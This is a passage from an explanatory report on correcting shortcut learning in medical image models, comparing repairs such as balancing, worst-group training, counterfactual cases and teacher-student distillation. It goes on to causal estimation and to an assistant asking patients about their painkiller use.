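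The retinal scans are better evidence for separation, because combining separation with balancing raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much steadier. Mutual information did almost as well without balancing, but took 76 minutes to train, compared with 10 minutes for the combination. On the digits, none of the methods helped much unless the cue matched the label in more than 85% of cases.

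#### Several cues at once

Müller and Berens dealt with one cue at a time, and they warn that a model may switch to another cue once it loses the first. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) trained models to detect pleural effusion in X-rays where both sex and age were misleadingly linked to it. When the researchers reversed both links in the test, models with ordinary training got 42.6% of cases right. An older method that separates out only one cue got 51.0%, about as good as guessing.

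Fay and colleagues' new method, which separates several cues at once, scored 70.4%, compared with 70.3% for balancing. On brain scans, where the task was to tell younger people from older ones, the new method scored 82.8% and balancing 81.9% when the cues were reversed, but balancing led by 87.3% to 82.6% when the cues were uninformative. Fay and colleagues point out that balancing more than tripled the brain-scan training set, so their method's main advantage may be a smaller training set. Developers still have to name every cue in advance.

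Separation also has a particular problem with treatments, because it assumes that the cue tells us nothing useful about the disease. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) note in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that this assumption may not always hold. It doesn't hold in the painkiller example. Painkillers lower fevers, so a fever is evidence about whether someone took one. A network that had to make its disease features independent of painkiller use might also suppress information about fever, and it could not take painkiller use into account when interpreting a normal temperature.

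### Training for the worst-off group or for stable rules

Developers can change the training objective instead of the data. Worst-group training, or Group DRO, sorts cases into groups by disease and cue, tracks the error in each group, and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.

At the 33% threshold used earlier, the trained painkiller model is wrong about every ill user who took no painkiller and every well user who took one. A rule that flags only people with a fever is right for at least 40% of every group. But it catches 500 infections among the training users, compared with 800 for the trained model, so helping the worst-off groups makes results worse for the others.

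Invariant risk minimization looks for a rule that is correct in every environment in the training data. We can check by hand what it would find in the earlier example of two hospitals with different painkiller habits. No single record has the same risk at both hospitals, and neither does "fever" or "painkiller" alone. The only estimate that is right at both is 10% for everyone, which is useless for diagnosis. Illness and painkillers affect fever in the same way at both hospitals, so developers would have to build the rule from that mechanism instead of requiring the same final risk everywhere.

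Neither Müller and Berens nor the reproducibility study described next tested invariant risk minimization. The evidence reported earlier on methods of this kind is not encouraging.

### Five repairs with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five repairs under conditions closer to those of a small hospital. Most of their models had 800 training images, only 8 of them in each group where the cue pointed the wrong way. They applied every repair to the same already trained network:

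- Last-layer retraining keeps the network's features and retrains only the final layer on a small balanced set. It assumes that the network has learned to see the disease but gives the cue too much weight.
- Worst-group training works as above.
- Projection finds the direction in the network's features that represents the cue, and moves every image to the same position along it.
- A sensitivity penalty finds the same direction and retrains the network to react less to it.
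- Counterfactual cases are images altered just enough to change the model's answer. An expert decides whether the disease itself changed. If not, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label.

The table shows the results on the medical images. The tissue images come from two hospitals whose slides have different tints, and the task is to find breast cancer that has spread. In the first version, nearly all healthy samples come from one hospital and nearly all cancers from the other. In the second, only the cancers come almost entirely from one hospital. The last column shows results for judging the growth stage of ovarian follicles, where the misleading cue is size and its link to growth stage occurs naturally. Scores are averages over the four combinations of label and cue.

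| Repair | Tissue, both classes lopsided | Tissue, cancers lopsided | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Worst-group training | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Projection | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual cases | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

No repair was best in every test. Counterfactual cases gave the highest average accuracy in six of the study's nine tests, some of which used photographs of faces or artificial squares instead of medical images. But in the second tissue test, they left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42% to 36%, while worst-group training raised it to 76%. The follicle test used only about 150 images, so small differences in that column mean little.

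The comparison also favoured counterfactual cases because the "expert" was another network, which the researchers had trained on balanced data that the other repairs never saw. Bender also co-invented the counterfactual method. Last-layer retraining normally uses fresh images, but here it had to reuse old ones. For most tests it had just 32, and the network usually classified them perfectly already, which left little error to learn from. It did much better in the follicle test, where it had 372 images.

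#### When nobody has labelled the cue

Every repair in the table except counterfactual cases needs labels for the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to do without them by using a tool that groups heat maps by similarity, hoping that images where the model used the cue would end up together.

This method worked well for the artificial squares. It gave no usable labels for either version of the face task in which the person's sex was the cue. In another face task, only 20% of the images it put in one rare group belonged there. It sometimes grouped images by a black bar or by background colour instead of by the cue. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by eye, knowing what they were looking for. With these labels, the gain from last-layer retraining on the follicles fell from 10.2 points to 3.6, and the sensitivity penalty left the model worse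 than before the repair.

Using counterfactual cases requires no cue labels, but somebody has to judge the altered images. Four altered images for each of 1,000 training and validation images require 4,000 judgements in a single round. The method can in principle work even if the records contain no exceptions to the misleading association, because it creates them. Delzer and Bender cite earlier work in which the method's inventors report success with such records.

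Choosing the best version of a repaired model was just as hard. The validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, so one lucky answer could decide the choice. Some repaired models did extremely well in validation but poorly in the final test. A hospital with only a handful of images from rare groups may therefore do better to collect more of them than to try a cleverer repair.

### Learning from a specialist model

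Boland and colleagues put the effort into curating a small data set that avoids the misleading link, then train a "specialist teacher" network on it. A second network, the "student", trains on the large flawed collection and also has to match the teacher's probabilities for each image. It has to match them at several intermediate layers as well as at the output, because shortcuts affect the middle of a network too.

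To detect collapsed lungs, a hospital could train the teacher on X-rays in which chest drains are equally common with and without a collapse. The student would still train on thousands of other images, but if it relied on drains, its answers would conflict with the teacher's.

Boland and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed ordinary training and several other repairs on chest X-rays, skin images and synthetic brain scans. In many cases, the student model did about as well as a model trained on unbiased data. Neither Müller and Berens nor Delzer and Bender tested the method, so these results lack the independent comparison that the other repairs have had.

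The method takes less work than most of the others because it doesn't need cue labels for the whole collection. But someone still has to know enough about possible shortcuts to choose clean images. If every image in the small set came from one scanner used for sicker patients, the teacher could pass on a new shortcut.

### Repairing a model that prescribes

These repairs depend on correct labels, so they can't fix a model that copies prescriptions. In the general practice described earlier, 80% of the patients with medication-overuse headache got painkillers. If developers count each of these patients ten times, the share is still 80%, so the model will still recommend painkillers.

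Causal estimation uses the patients' outcomes instead. Developers can compare patients of similar severity, as in the earlier example, or weight each patient by 1 divided by their chance of getting the treatment they received. Both methods give the correct benefit of withdrawal, 6 fewer headache days a month.

However, the estimate depends heavily on one patient. Only 1 of the 25 severe patients withdrew, so the weighting uses that patient to represent all 25. If that patient had reported 30 headache days instead of 20, the estimated benefit would have fallen from 6 days to 1. Weighting also could not have removed the effect of severity if nobody had recorded it.

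A randomized trial solves both problems. If a coin toss decides who withdraws, about half the severe patients will end up in each group. Randomization will also roughly balance anything the doctors noticed but never wrote down, which reweighting old records cannot guarantee. If headache days vary between patients with a standard deviation of 8, a trial would need about 56 patients, 28 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-day benefit. This practice doesn't have that many patients.

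Trials are also slow, and some would be unethical, such as one that randomly sent people with a suspected brain haemorrhage home with a painkiller. Trial patients may differ from those the model is later used for, so developers still need to consider shifts between the two groups. For many questions, they will have to combine a few trials with careful analysis of records and be open about what the records leave out.

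### Asking why the patient takes painkillers

A conversational assistant can ask for the missing reason itself. In the clinic with standing prescriptions, the answer changes the decision only for patients who took a painkiller and have no fever. Their risk is 7% with a prescription and 36% without one, and the threshold for flagging is 30%. Patients who took a painkiller and have a fever are above the threshold either way, so the assistant should flag them regardless. It therefore needs to ask only 3,680 of the 10,000 patients. Compared with flagging only fevers, acting on their answers would catch the extra 336 infections in the earlier table, but would also raise 599 more false alarms.

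This assumes that patients answer correctly and that the model uses their answers, but the altered transfusion case showed that language models may not use them. There is little direct evidence that asking helps. Dubois's informal trial with ChatGPT suggests that it does, but the trial involved one doctor and one invented headache. Auger and Scott's simulation shows how much a complete history helps, but a scripted doctor asked the questions, so it doesn't show that a model would ask the right ones. A proper test would give the same patients to an assistant with and without an instruction to ask about missing history, then compare the advice.

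For an assistant that recommends headache treatment, asking how many days a month the patient takes headache medication may be more useful than asking why they take it, since the answer could reveal medication overuse. A patient who has a headache with a stiff neck and confusion needs urgent care, and the assistant should say so before asking either question.
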